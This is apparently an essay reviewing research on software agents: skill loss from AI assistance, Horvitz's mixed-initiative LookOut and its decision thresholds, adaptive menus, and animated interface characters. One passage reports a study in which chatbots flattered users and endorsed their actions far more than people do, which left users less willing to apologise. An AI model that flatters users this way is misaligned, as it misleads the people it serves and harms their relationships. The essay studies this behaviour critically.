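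The analogy also fails for judgement, taste and writing, which are partly valuable for their effect on the person doing the work. Someone who has an agent write a letter of condolence may not spend any time thinking about the person who died. Who did the work can also matter to the reader, whereas a car runs equally well whoever fixed it. *PAUSE* (2026) describes a study of email replies drafted by AI, in which recipients who suspected AI had helped trusted the sender less. In another study it describes, novice designers who used the image generator Midjourney produced less varied designs than those who used an ordinary image search or no aid, and often copied details from the generated pictures.

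Maes similarly told Edge that people should be careful about delegating the choice of news or new music, because an agent that supplies more of what they already like will give them "tunnel vision". Her group built two versions of a newspaper agent to show the difference between selecting articles for the reader and highlighting them. The highlighting version left the whole paper in place and marked the articles it predicted the reader would want, so readers could still come across kinds of articles they had not read before.

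Her reply to Lanier also assumes that people use the time they save to learn something else. Some may, but the recent experiments measure what people failed to learn from the task they handed over, and provide little evidence about how they used the time.

### Skills that people lose or never learn

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

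The assisted group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill people most need for checking AI-written code. The assisted group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time talking to the assistant, in one case 11 minutes. More than half of the programmers had at least seven years' experience, and the assisted programmers scored lower on average at every level of experience.

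Shen and Tamkin think mistakes explain much of the difference. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, and the median programmer with AI ran into one. Some errors were typing slips, but others were hard to fix without understanding how Trio worked. A few programmers with AI said afterwards that they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention.

The researchers also watched recordings of the assisted group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant:

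| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
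| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People in the first and last rows all had the assistant write their code, but the two in the last row then tried to understand it. This suggests that delegation need not prevent learning if people study the result. The groups are tiny, though, and people chose their own way of working, so those two might have learned more than the others anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and the programmers had no particular reason to want to know Trio. The study shows that they learned less, which is different from losing a skill they already had. Shen and Tamkin expected a fully agentic tool to have a larger effect because it would require even less of the user, but they tested only a chat assistant.

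A larger trial, with about a thousand high-school students, found a similar harm in mathematics. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), students with a tutor based on GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, then 17% worse on an exam they took unaided. A version designed to support learning partly avoided this harm, as Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*.

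*PAUSE* also describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could answer for them, and they later remembered less in supervised tests. The analysis covers a much longer period than the experiments, but it is weaker evidence about the cause because other things also changed for students in those years.

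AI can also improve skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures, a large effect. The participants did the task themselves, whereas an agent normally does it for the user, so the result supports AI tutors more than it supports agents. A single system could still do some tasks for a user and coach them in others.

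### Giving up sooner

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after an explicit warning. These people may have been able to do the work themselves but not wanted to.

Liu and colleagues tried to measure people's willingness to try separately from their ability. They recruited 354 Americans online to solve fraction problems, and gave about half of them a GPT-5 assistant for the first twelve. The assistant already had the correct solutions, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. It then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had been given the assistant solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. Nobody lost money for a wrong answer or a skipped problem, so the researchers treated skipping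 as a sign that people had stopped trying.

This experiment was flawed because it excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak students with the assistant could pass by copying. In a second experiment, with 667 people, the researchers used a test beforehand to exclude those who couldn't do simple fractions. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was no longer statistically significant. They found the same general pattern in a third experiment, on reading comprehension.

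In the second experiment, the problem was concentrated among the 61% of assistant users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the people who had never had an assistant. Again, people chose how to use the assistant. The few who ignored it solved 89%, well above the 77% solved by the group without one, so people who turn down help probably differ from the rest in other ways.

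This casts doubt on Lanier's concession that real agents would make his objections moot, because this assistant was always right and people who relied on it still did worse afterwards. It also casts doubt on Maes's reply, which assumed that help would always be available. But people don't forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes, so the participants probably did worse because they had missed some practice, and some may have been annoyed at having to work again without the answers.

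Whether such effects build up over years is a separate question. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* cites a study that surveyed 299 science and engineering students and proposed a cycle in which delegation weakens people's ability to work alone, so they delegate more. A survey can suggest such a cycle, but showing that it happens would take a study that followed people over time.

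Maes co-wrote one study that did follow people for four months. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays in three sessions using a language model, a search engine or no tools, and recorded their brains' electrical activity. The group with the language model showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. In a fourth session, 18 people changed conditions. Those who gave up the language model showed lower connectivity in some frequency bands, which the researchers interpreted as under-engagement. Those who had started without tools and now used the model remembered more of what they had written.

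The researchers called this effect "cognitive debt", meaning that people save effort now but suffer for it later. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, argued for a more conservative reading, and Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported scientists' warnings against reading too much into such a small experiment. Their caution is justified. A brain that does less of the work should show less activity, and that alone doesn't show harm. The evidence for a lasting debt comes from the fourth session, which divided 18 people between two conditions. Those who had just given up the language model had also had less practice at writing without one.

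### Who people think they are

Lanier's deepest worry was that people would come to see themselves as a recommendation profile describes them, for example as a "jazz fan, budget traveller", and lose a more generous idea of what they might become. This can happen to someone who keeps all their skills, and it need not happen to someone who forgets how to do fractions, so quizzes and skipped problems do not measure it.

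The essay study's question about ownership is a little more relevant. Shneiderman said in 1997 that users want to feel they did the job themselves, "not some magical agent", and people who wrote with a language model did feel less ownership of their essays. But this is almost the opposite of what Lanier feared, because a writer who says "that essay isn't really mine" still distinguishes themselves from the program.

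In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, their third, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot that either took their side or challenged them. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had not. Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again. Across 11 commercial models, the researchers found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

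Lanier argues that people reduce themselves to match the program's picture of them, whereas here the program enlarged the picture they already had of themselves. Both effects make people less likely to change, and Lanier's main question was whether people would keep an open mind about what they could become.

The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people *more* willing to apologise, which would favour AI advice. It also measured what people said they would do after a single conversation, and the "dependence" in the paper's title is mostly people saying they would be willing to use the chatbot again.

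Michael Schrage of MIT has recently restated Lanier's fifth step without claiming that agents are imaginary. In his example, described by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a finance chief preparing for an earnings call wants to question assumptions and keep options open, but by midnight only wants to get seventeen decisions out of the way. An agent told to clear the queue satisfies the later wish at the expense of the earlier one. Schrage warns that an agent perfectly aligned with what someone wanted yesterday can lock them into being who they were yesterday. He proposes that agents hold some decisions, along with the reasoning behind them, for a human to review first.

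Lanier's argument is theoretical, and few studies measure anything like the effect he describes. A good test would randomly assign people to live with or without an agent for several years, then compare how varied their interests were and how they described themselves. Lanier thought that people who accept a theory of what they are can never find out what they might otherwise have been. That is true of any one person, but a comparison group could show whether people with agents had, on average, become narrower.

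## When software should act on a guess about the user

An agent can also cause trouble immediately by guessing wrong. At the January debate, an audience member said that both speakers wanted to protect the user's control, yet studies kept showing that users make many mistakes, and asked how their positions applied to cockpits and medical systems, where people must decide quickly. Maes replied that she had been working on a completely different kind of application. Shneiderman and Maes record her as saying that if a web agent suggests a page that does not interest the user, "it is not a big deal." She expected agents that always did the right thing to be very hard to build, but thought a great many tasks did not require them.

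Shneiderman worried that operators would switch off systems they could not predict, so he wanted designers to test such interfaces thoroughly, train people for every emergency and keep things very simple.

Most mistakes an agent could make in office work, such as archiving a bill, declining an invitation or sending a reply too early, are worse than showing a dull web page but less serious than causing a plane crash. Maes's answer suggests keeping agents away from serious mistakes, but it doesn't specify how sure an agent should be before it risks a moderate one. Users of her mail agent set the confidence thresholds themselves. Two years after the debate, Horvitz offered a way to calculate them.

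### How LookOut worked

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz opposed both building complicated reasoning to compensate for a bad interface and insisting on direct manipulation where automation could save a lot of effort. He thought agents often guessed badly, ignored the downsides of acting, acted at the wrong moment and gave users too few ways to correct the result.

His example, LookOut, was an addition to Microsoft's mail and calendar program, Outlook. Without it, someone who received an invitation by email had to open the calendar, find the day, and type in the time and subject. LookOut examined each message the user opened and estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead.

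Suppose a colleague writes, "Could we grab lunch tomorrow to go over the budget?" If LookOut goes ahead, it counts from the date of the message, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email means today. It uses "grab lunch" to estimate the time of day, then opens an appointment form and fills in what it can. The user corrects the form and saves it. If the colleague had written only "some time next week", LookOut would show that week in the calendar and leave the rest to the user. Horvitz's principle was that an uncertain program should do less, but do it correctly. Even a wrong guess usually left the user near the right place in the calendar.

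In practice, mixed initiative meant that either LookOut or the user could take the first step. The user could start LookOut by clicking an icon, and could edit or reject anything it produced. A cautious user could set it to act only when clicked. In that mode, it could still show a red tick whenever it would otherwise have acted, and a summary of what it would have done. The user could then easily check how good its guesses were before giving it more freedom.

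Horvitz wanted LookOut to behave like a "courteous butler", a comparison Negroponte had used before him, but he specified the behaviour in more detail. If the user ignored a question, LookOut waited for a time that depended on its estimate of how likely they were to want help, then apologised and disappeared.

LookOut's probabilities came from a text classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort text into categories. Horvitz's group trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Meetings probably account for much less than half of most people's mail, so a classifier trained this way may overestimate how often users want their calendar unless its designers correct for the difference. LookOut continued to learn from each user. If someone opened the calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as another relevant example.

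### Deriving the threshold

Call the probability that the user has the goal *p*. The program can act or not, and the user can have the goal or not, which makes four possible outcomes. Horvitz gave each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. Here are some invented values for LookOut:

| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut opens an appointment form | 1.0 | 0.0 |
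| LookOut does nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Doing nothing gets 0.4 when the user wants to schedule, because they can still do it by hand. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

Acting: *p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 0.0

Doing nothing: *p* × 0.4 + (1 − *p*) × 1.0

If *p* is 0.7, acting scores 0.70 and doing nothing scores 0.58, so LookOut should act. If *p* is 0.5, acting scores 0.50 and doing nothing scores 0.70, so it should do nothing.

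The two choices are equally good at a threshold that Horvitz called *p\**. To find it, take the *gain* from acting rightly, which is the difference between the two utilities when the user has the goal (1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6). Then take the *loss* from acting wrongly, which is the difference when they don't (1.0 − 0.0 = 1). Acting is worth it when the gain, weighted by the chance of being right, exceeds the loss, weighted by the chance of being wrong. At the threshold these are equal:

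*p\** × gain = (1 − *p\**) × loss

Solving for *p\** gives:

*p\** = loss ÷ (loss + gain)

With these numbers, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1.6, or 0.625. Now suppose the program would accept the invitation by sending a reply that the user cannot take back, and that sending it wrongly causes a loss of 10. The threshold rises to 10 ÷ 10.6, or about 0.94. A loss of 10 is outside Horvitz's scale, but dividing both the loss and the gain by ten gives the same threshold, because only their ratio matters.

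Maes's choice of tasks makes sense under this formula. If an unwanted web page lowers the user's utility by 0.05 and a good one raises it by 0.6, the threshold is about 0.08. An agent like Letizia, which guesses people's interests by counting words, can therefore be wrong nine times out of ten and still be worth having.

High stakes alone do not rule out automation. In a cockpit, doing nothing can be as disastrous as doing the wrong thing. If a system can prevent a crash by acting correctly (a gain of 10) and cause one by acting wrongly (a loss of 10), the formula gives a threshold of only 0.5. High stakes do make it more important to estimate *p* well and to consider what the crew will do if the system surprises them.

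### Asking first

A program can also ask the user when its guess is uncertain. This adds two utilities, one for asking a user who has the goal and one for asking a user who does not. Asking usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but is slightly worse than doing the right thing without asking.

Suppose asking scores 0.85 when the user wants to schedule, because they have to answer, and 0.8 when they don't, because the question interrupts them. LookOut should then do nothing when *p* is below about 0.31, ask when it is between 0.31 and 0.84, and act when it is higher. At the old threshold of 0.625, asking scores 0.83, while acting and doing nothing each score 0.625.

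For the irreversible reply, the upper threshold rises to about 0.98, but the lower one stays at 0.31 because the harm from a wrong action does not affect the choice between asking and doing nothing. So the program should ask more often as actions become more dangerous, as many current agents do by requiring approval. This assumes that the user reads the question and answers it correctly.

If the user is concentrating so hard that a question scores only 0.7 when they have the goal and 0.3 when they don't, LookOut should never ask and should return to the single threshold of 0.625.

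### What the calculation leaves out

The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to supply the utilities. LookOut came with default utilities, and users could change these or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz pointed out that anyone who sets a threshold is implicitly choosing utilities. For example, telling a program to act at a probability of 0.8 implies that a wrong action does four times as much harm as a right one does good. Few people know whether that ratio is right for an unwanted appointment form, and it may change when they are in a hurry.

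Acceptance is a poor guide for designers trying to learn the utilities, because people may accept a suggestion when doing so is less trouble than rejecting it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that offer help without waiting for a request, argues that acceptance rates alone cannot show whether such a system is worth deploying. It proposes also evaluating whether the user authorised the action, whether they can reverse it and how useful it is in the long term.

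The harm done by an interruption is also hard to estimate. Horvitz addressed part of the problem by studying when to interrupt. His group recorded how long several users spent on a message before opening LookOut themselves. People spent longer on longer messages, but the time levelled off for very long ones, and LookOut timed its offers to match. It could also adjust this timing to an individual user. But each calculation covers a single message and leaves out earlier interruptions, even though the tenth of the morning may annoy someone much more than the first.

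Recent designs address this more directly. *Proactive AI* (2026), which builds on Horvitz's account, requires agents to respect quiet hours and limits on how often they may contact the user. An external policy sets these limits, so the agent cannot decide that its message is important enough to break them. *See, Foresee, Act* (2026) describes a shop assistant system that chooses between five interventions, including "Hold", which means doing nothing. The system predicts the outcome of each intervention, including Hold.

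The most serious omission is surprise. The more closely a program fits its behaviour to the moment, the harder it is for the user to predict. Horvitz let the threshold for acting depend on the situation. It rises when the user is absorbed in another task, because an unwanted window then does more harm. It falls when the user is rushed, or has a large screen on which the window covers less of their work. Each adjustment is sensible, but together they mean LookOut might open an appointment form for a message on a desktop computer and ignore the same message on a laptop. Horvitz did not report an experiment on whether people minded this inconsistency or whether LookOut saved them time.

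### Menus that rearrange themselves

Researchers have mainly used menus and toolbars to test how much such surprises hinder users. A menu that moves an item to the top acts on a guess that the user will want it next. In a laboratory, it can do this hundreds of times an hour, and a wrong guess wastes only a second or two.

Mitchell and Shneiderman (1989), in *Dynamic versus static menus*, had 63 people complete 24 tasks, half with menus in a fixed order and half with menus that kept the most frequently chosen items at the top. In the first set of tasks, people with the changing menus were significantly slower. In the second set, the type of menu made no difference to their speed. But 81% of the participants preferred the fixed menus.

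In 1985, however, an experiment by Saul Greenberg and Ian Witten had found that people could look up names in a telephone directory faster if its menus reorganised themselves around the most frequently used entries. *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, a 2006 paper by Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues, suggested that this worked because the directory had over a thousand entries, too many for anyone to learn where they all were, so rearranging them disrupted little.

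Shneiderman himself helped find a design that worked better, the split menu, which puts a few frequently used items above a line and leaves the rest below in their usual order. In *Split Menus* (1994), Sears and Shneiderman found that this cut selection times by 17% to 58% in workplace tests. The menus used data about past behaviour but changed rarely, at most once a session.

A decade later, Findlater and McGrenere, in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, tested what happened when split menus changed more often, and whether the software or the user should change them. Twenty-seven students used three versions. The static menu never changed. The adaptive menu updated its top four items after each selection, based on what the student had used recently and often. The adaptable menu's top section started empty, and students could move items into it by clicking arrows.

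The students made 200 selections with each menu, had a break in which they could customise the adaptable one, then made the same 200 selections again. The sequences came from the records of an office assistant who used Microsoft Word, but with names of cities, drinks and so on in place of Word's commands, so that nobody could benefit from knowing the program. The results for the second round were:

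| Menu | Average time, all 27 students | Average time, the 22 who customised properly | Students who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 306.5 seconds | 301.8 seconds | 4 |
| Adaptable | 318.8 seconds | 300.7 seconds | 15 |
| Adaptive | 331.6 seconds | 326.9 seconds | 8 |

The adaptive menu was significantly slower than the static one. But the comparison favored the static menu, because the researchers had put the four items each student would need most at the top of it, and no designer could know those items in advance. The adaptive menu started with the same four items, so many of its changes replaced a good choice with a worse one.

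The adaptable menu is more impressive, because students who customised it matched the ideal static menu using only their own experience. However, they spent an average of 142 seconds customising, which the table does not include. The 22 customisers then saved about 26 seconds per 200 selections compared with the adaptive menu. Since 200 selections represented about four weeks of the assistant's work, they would need about five months to recover the time. They would recover it much sooner if the alternative were a menu that nobody had customised.

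Some people also never customise, which is a weakness in Shneiderman's preference for letting users make the changes. Four of the five students who failed to customise properly had used the adaptable menu first, before they could see from the other versions why it helps to have frequent items at the top. Findlater and McGrenere proposed a mixed-initiative menu that would suggest items to add or remove and let the user decide, but did not test one.

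### Accuracy against predictability

Gajos and colleagues thought the earlier menus had failed partly because they moved commands. Someone who has learned where a command is will look in the old place and find something else, even if the software guessed correctly. Horvitz's four outcomes do not include this problem, because he treats a correct guess as good for the user.

Gajos and colleagues built a version of Word that copied commands to an extra toolbar and left the originals where they were. They compared it with a version that moved commands out of submenus onto the main toolbar, a version that highlighted them in magenta, and ordinary Word. The researchers calculated that moving commands would save the most effort. But the 26 people who tried all four on realistic tasks preferred the extra toolbar, and several liked being able to ignore it. Participants found the highlighting distracting.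 Their times did not differ clearly between versions, so the researchers gave eight colleagues the simpler task of finding and clicking buttons. These colleagues were significantly faster with the extra toolbar than with ordinary Word. Moving commands produced a smaller improvement, which was not statistically significant.

This left open whether understanding the toolbar mattered more than finding the right button on it. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues varied the two separately in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (2008). They asked 23 people to find and click 60 buttons with each of four toolbars. Two toolbars were predictable because they held the eight most recently used buttons, a rule that most people worked out. The other two changed at random. The researchers chose the sequence of buttons to click so that one toolbar of each type held the needed button 50% of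 the time and the other held it 70% of the time.

| Toolbar | Time to finish | Used the toolbar when it held the right button | Felt in control (out of 7) | Found it frustrating (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 50% accurate | 196 seconds | 69% | 3.19 | 4.23 |
| Predictable, 50% accurate | 199 seconds | 73% | 4.41 | 3.50 |
| Random, 70% accurate | 176 seconds | 89% | 4.27 | 2.55 |
| Predictable, 70% accurate | 177 seconds | 84% | 5.05 | 2.73 |

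Predictability made no significant difference to speed or to how much people used the toolbar, while accuracy improved both. The researchers had expected predictability to matter more for use and satisfaction. People did rate themselves as more in control when they could predict the toolbar, which gives Shneiderman's view some support. But they felt almost as much in control with the random toolbar that was usually right as with the predictable one that was right half the time. This counts against the idea that the feeling of control comes mainly from predictability.

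Many participants assumed that the random toolbar was trying to guess their needs or help them, although it was not. This fits Lanier's view that people were too ready to credit programs with intelligence. But the participants did not trust the extra toolbar blindly. Eye tracking of some of them suggested that they were less likely to look there first when it was less accurate.

The experiments suggest that people benefit from adaptation when the software is usually right, changes slowly or in one marked place, and leaves familiar things alone. Copying a command instead of moving it works well because a wrong guess then wastes little more than a glance. In Horvitz's terms, this lowers the threshold for acting, so a designer can use a less accurate program. Large, unfamiliar collections are also promising, because wrong guesses do less harm where people have few habits to disrupt.

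The results are much less informative about mistakes with serious consequences. Someone who looks at the wrong toolbar can quickly check the right one, and hardly needs to understand why the button was missing. But if a program sends the wrong email, the user needs to know what else it might send. The experiments were also short, and the 2008 one had no fixed toolbar for comparison. It showed which kind of adaptation people preferred, but not whether they would have been better off with none.

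### Mixed initiative for language models

In March 2025, the conference that had hosted the first debate held a workshop in Cagliari, Italy, on combining agents with direct manipulation. Its organisers were Lieberman, who had built Letizia and had been in the audience in 1997, and Karthik Dinakar and Meng-Hsin Wu of the software company Pienso. In *MIND (Mixed-Initiative Next-gen Design)*, Dinakar, Lieberman and Wu (2025) listed four problems with language models: they make things up, their output is unpredictable, people can't see how they work, and they are hard to customise. The three argued that solving these problems would take better mixed-initiative interfaces as well as better algorithms.

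This was a research proposal with no experiment behind it, and the toolbar study gives some reason to expect more from better algorithms than the organisers did. In that study, people worked faster, felt more in control and became less frustrated when the software became more accurate, even though the interface stayed the same. But a more accurate model still lacks information the user hasn't given it, and it may still do something the user can't undo. To address those problems, the interface has to let people see what the program is about to do and change it.

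*MIND'25*, a workshop at ACM IUI, listed the evaluation of mixed-initiative interfaces among the topics in its call for papers. Another workshop at the conference dealt with agents that act unprompted. Its organisers complained that researchers were still designing and testing such agents with methods meant for systems that wait for instructions (ACM IUI, 2025). A test that begins with a clear request cannot show whether an agent should intervene without one.

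*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) calls mixed initiative an old idea that language models have made practical. It cites a study of 272 people who preferred more proactive AI when it recommended things to them. That fits Horvitz's formula, since a bad recommendation does little harm, but the study does not show that people want the same initiative from an agent that can spend their money.

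Language models also make the calculation harder. LookOut had to estimate the probability of a single goal, whereas an agent asked to "sort out Thursday's lunch" might reasonably book a table, move the meeting or cancel it, each with its own drawbacks. The agent can ask a more useful question than LookOut could, such as whether the guests already know about the change, but the user still has to be there to answer it.

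## Whether agents should have faces and personalities

Participants in the debate often conflated whether software should act for people with whether it should look or talk like a person. Horvitz's LookOut separated the two. It could ask its questions through an animated character that spoke aloud and listened for the answer, but its guesses about the user did not depend on the character. Software can also act for its owner without having a face, as a mail rule does, or talk without acting, as when a car's voice warning says a door is open and the driver has to close it.

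An anthropomorphic interface presents the software as a person or character, through a face, a name, a voice or a manner of speech. Shneiderman objected to these interfaces more firmly than to automation, which he would accept if users kept control.

### What a character leads people to expect

In the January debate, as Shneiderman and Maes record, Shneiderman argued that a human-like presentation misleads designers and deceives users. He said it also makes people more anxious about computers, makes software harder to predict and control, weakens users' responsibility for the result, and takes away their sense of accomplishment. He did not think interaction between people was a good model for an interface at all. His evidence that day was mostly the commercial failure of chatty bank machines, the Postal Buddy, and Microsoft Bob.

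Apple had already run into some of these problems with an encyclopedia of early American history. Its designers added "guides", small pictures of stock characters such as a settler woman, an inventor and a preacher, each of which suggested articles that matched the character's interests. Erickson reports that when high-school students tried it, they often assumed that the inventor *was* Samuel Morse if his first suggestion was a biography of Morse. One student got angry when the preacher led her to an article on Illinois for no reason she could see, and refused to keep following him. When a bug made a guide vanish, another student concluded that it was angry, and asked whether it would stay if he took its next suggestion.

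That student tried to placate a program when he should have reported a fault, which is close to what Shneiderman feared. These are only anecdotes, though, and nobody gave other students the same suggestions in a plain list for comparison.

Brenda Laurel, a designer with a background in theatre, made the best-known case for presenting agents as characters in a 1990 essay, "Interface Agents: Metaphors with Character". She argued that a character is a compact way to convey what a program will do, because people are good at predicting behaviour from a few visible traits. In Erickson's paraphrase of her example, someone might expect an agent drawn as a dog to fetch the electronic newspaper, but would not expect it to have opinions about the contents.

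Erickson took this further, arguing that people know objects stay where they are put, so a folder that collected documents by itself would make every other folder on the screen less predictable. If only characters act by themselves, users can tell at a glance which parts of the screen might do something. He thought characters might be most useful for showing that a program has very little intelligence.

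So a character can make software more predictable, contrary to Shneiderman's list, but only if its apparent abilities match the real ones. The dog easily meets this condition. No software of the time could have matched the apparent abilities of the man in a bow tie in Apple's film, and Laurel herself warned that people might expect human understanding from a human-like character. It is also hard to find a character that matches a program with uneven abilities. Erickson pointed out that people have little experience of anything that is extremely intelligent in one narrow area and stupid in the next, so there is no obvious character to draw.

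### Social responses without a face

Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford found that people treat a computer socially even when it is not presented as a character. In one experiment, which Erickson describes in simplified form, people took a lesson on a computer, then a test, and then heard an evaluation that praised the lesson. Some used the same computer for all three, while others used a second computer for the test and evaluation. People rated the lesson much more favourably if the praise had come from the second computer, just as they give more weight to praise from a third person than to boasting. The computers had voices but no faces, names or personalities. Reeves and Nass (1996) summed up this line of research in the claim that "media equal real life".

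An audience member raised the Stanford work in January and predicted that Shneiderman would just tell designers not to use speech. Shneiderman replied that speaking uses short-term memory that people need to solve problems, and that speech was useful mainly for disabled users and people whose hands or eyes are busy. That is a reason to avoid talking computers, but it doesn't address the point that people will treat them as social beings anyway.

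If a voice is enough to trigger social responses, critics of agents cannot remove the risks Shneiderman described by removing the cartoon, and designers who want those responses do not need one. Some researchers went further and argued that because people apply social rules to computers, the two interact socially. Erickson disagreed, because social interaction requires both sides to take part and the computers of the time could not. He thought this inability made the designer's problem worse, because people would expect manners and understanding from something that had neither.

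### How Maes changed her mind

Maes's early agents had faces so that users could see the agent's confidence in its prediction without reading a number. The face was a cartoon in the corner of her group's mail and calendar programs. Newt, a news filter from the same laboratory, used cartoon characters whose costumes showed which news subjects they covered. *Agents with Faces* (Koda 1996) reports that users who knew how Newt worked could relate a character's behaviour to what the program was doing, and trusted it. Users who didn't know, and so most needed the characters' help, could do neither.

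By January 1997, Maes had come to favor invisible agents like Firefly's. Her evidence was a commercial success rather than an experiment. The best experiment from her group, which she had supervised, had finished five months earlier, and its results were more favorable to giving agents faces.

### Faces in surveys, card games and classrooms

Janet Walker, Lee Sproull and R. Subramani (1994) compared three ways of giving people a questionnaire on a computer. One group read the questions as text. The other two listened to a synthetic talking face, either neutral or stern, and typed their answers. The two groups with a face spent more time, wrote more comments and made fewer mistakes. The stern face, whose only difference was that the inner ends of its eyebrows were pulled in and down, increased all three effects, but people liked it and the experience less.

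In a survey, a face may get longer answers that are less true. *Mediated Faces* (Donath, 2001) describes related work by Sproull and others in which people answered questions about themselves fairly plainly when they read them as text, but tried to present themselves in the best possible light when the questions came from a face.

Tomoko Koda, Maes's student, wanted to test faces in software that people used by choice, so she put a poker game on the web in the summer of 1996. More than 1,000 people visited and 157 filled in a questionnaire. In the first of five experiments, 25 people played against a cartoon woman and an "Invisible Man" shown as a white square. Both opponents used the same strategy.

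| Average rating out of 7 | Cartoon face | No face |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 3.64 | 3.80 |
| Likable | 5.08 | 3.72 |
| Engaging | 4.60 | 3.32 |
| Comfortable to play against | 4.88 | 3.36 |

The differences in the last three rows were statistically significant. People paid attention to the face but said it did not distract them much (2.84 out of 7), and even those who disapproved of faces on computers preferred the opponent with one. One player said he had fallen in love with the cartoon woman and played for more than two hours to keep seeing her.

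The face did not make the opponent seem smarter. Koda had also asked 16 students to judge pictures of possible opponents before any game, and they rated a man as more intelligent than a dog, 3.88 to 2.63. Another 23 people rated the two about equal after playing against both, 3.73 for the man and 3.82 for the dog. This suggests that a realistic face won't make people overrate a program for long, at least where they can see how well it performs, which is harder in most office work than in poker.

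A less reassuring result came from her smallest experiment, in which 20 people played poker against three copies of the cartoon woman. One copy's expressions matched its cards, another's were deceptive, and the third kept a straight face. Players rated how far they believed the expressions, and the honest and deceptive faces received the same average, 4.79. With so few players, a real difference could have gone unnoticed, and bluffing is part of poker. Still, the experiment is one of the few direct tests of Shneiderman's charge that faces deceive.

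The opponents in Koda's study played against people instead of acting on their behalf. Akikazu Takeuchi and a colleague at Sony came closer to an agent with a program that helped people win a card game and appeared as either a face or an arrow. According to Koda, people found the face entertaining and the arrow useful and reliable.

The most cited study in education is *The Persona Effect* (Lester, Converse and colleagues, 1997). One hundred pupils, with an average age of 12, spent about an hour designing plants to survive in different environments. They had help from Herman the Bug, a talkative cartoon insect that flew around the screen and dived into the plants. Each pupil had one of five versions of Herman. The most expressive explained principles through speech and animation and gave specific suggestions. Others did only some of this, and a muted version gave no advice when pupils went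 wrong.

Pupils scored higher on a 13-question test afterwards than before, and those whose Herman explained principles improved most. Pupils also liked Herman, which the researchers called the persona effect, and the researchers were surprised that this held even for the muted version. Pupils rated the usefulness of the muted Herman's advice at 4.5 out of 5, the same as for the fully expressive one. The muted Herman still introduced the problems, congratulated pupils and made choices for them that didn't affect the plant. But he withheld the real advice, so the high rating suggests that pupils were rating his company. This gives some support to Shneiderman as well as to the makers of cartoon tutors.

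All five versions included Herman, so the experiment could not show whether pupils learned more with him than without him. Moreno, Mayer, Lester and colleagues (2001) tested that. Students remembered more and solved new problems better when they heard the explanations than when they read them on the screen. Seeing the character or a video of a human face made no difference to their scores.

Dehn and van Mulken (2000), in *The impact of animated interface agents*, reviewed the experiments up to that time and concluded that the effect of adding a character depended on the kind of character and the task. A later survey by Foster was more favourable, finding that a character with suitable gestures and expressions improved the interaction in almost all the studies it covered. However, some of those studies compared one version of a character with another, so they could show which gestures worked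 better but not whether having a character was better than having none.

These results suggest that a face draws attention and effort, and that people usually enjoy it. This helps in a game, may help a bored pupil keep going, and has mixed effects in a survey. A face does little for learning or for how competent a program seems once people have used it. But people delegate a task in order to give it less attention, so the main benefit of a face is of little use in an agent that files mail. None of these experiments gave people an agent to use for months, and a bungee-jumping bug probably becomes less funny with repetition.

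### Bob and the paperclip

Microsoft drew on the Stanford research for two products. Bob, released in 1995, replaced the desktop with pictures of rooms in a house, where an animated guide such as a dog called Rover offered a few choices in speech balloons. According to Koda, this was meant to let beginners concentrate on one source of help without too many options. Microsoft dropped Bob within about a year.

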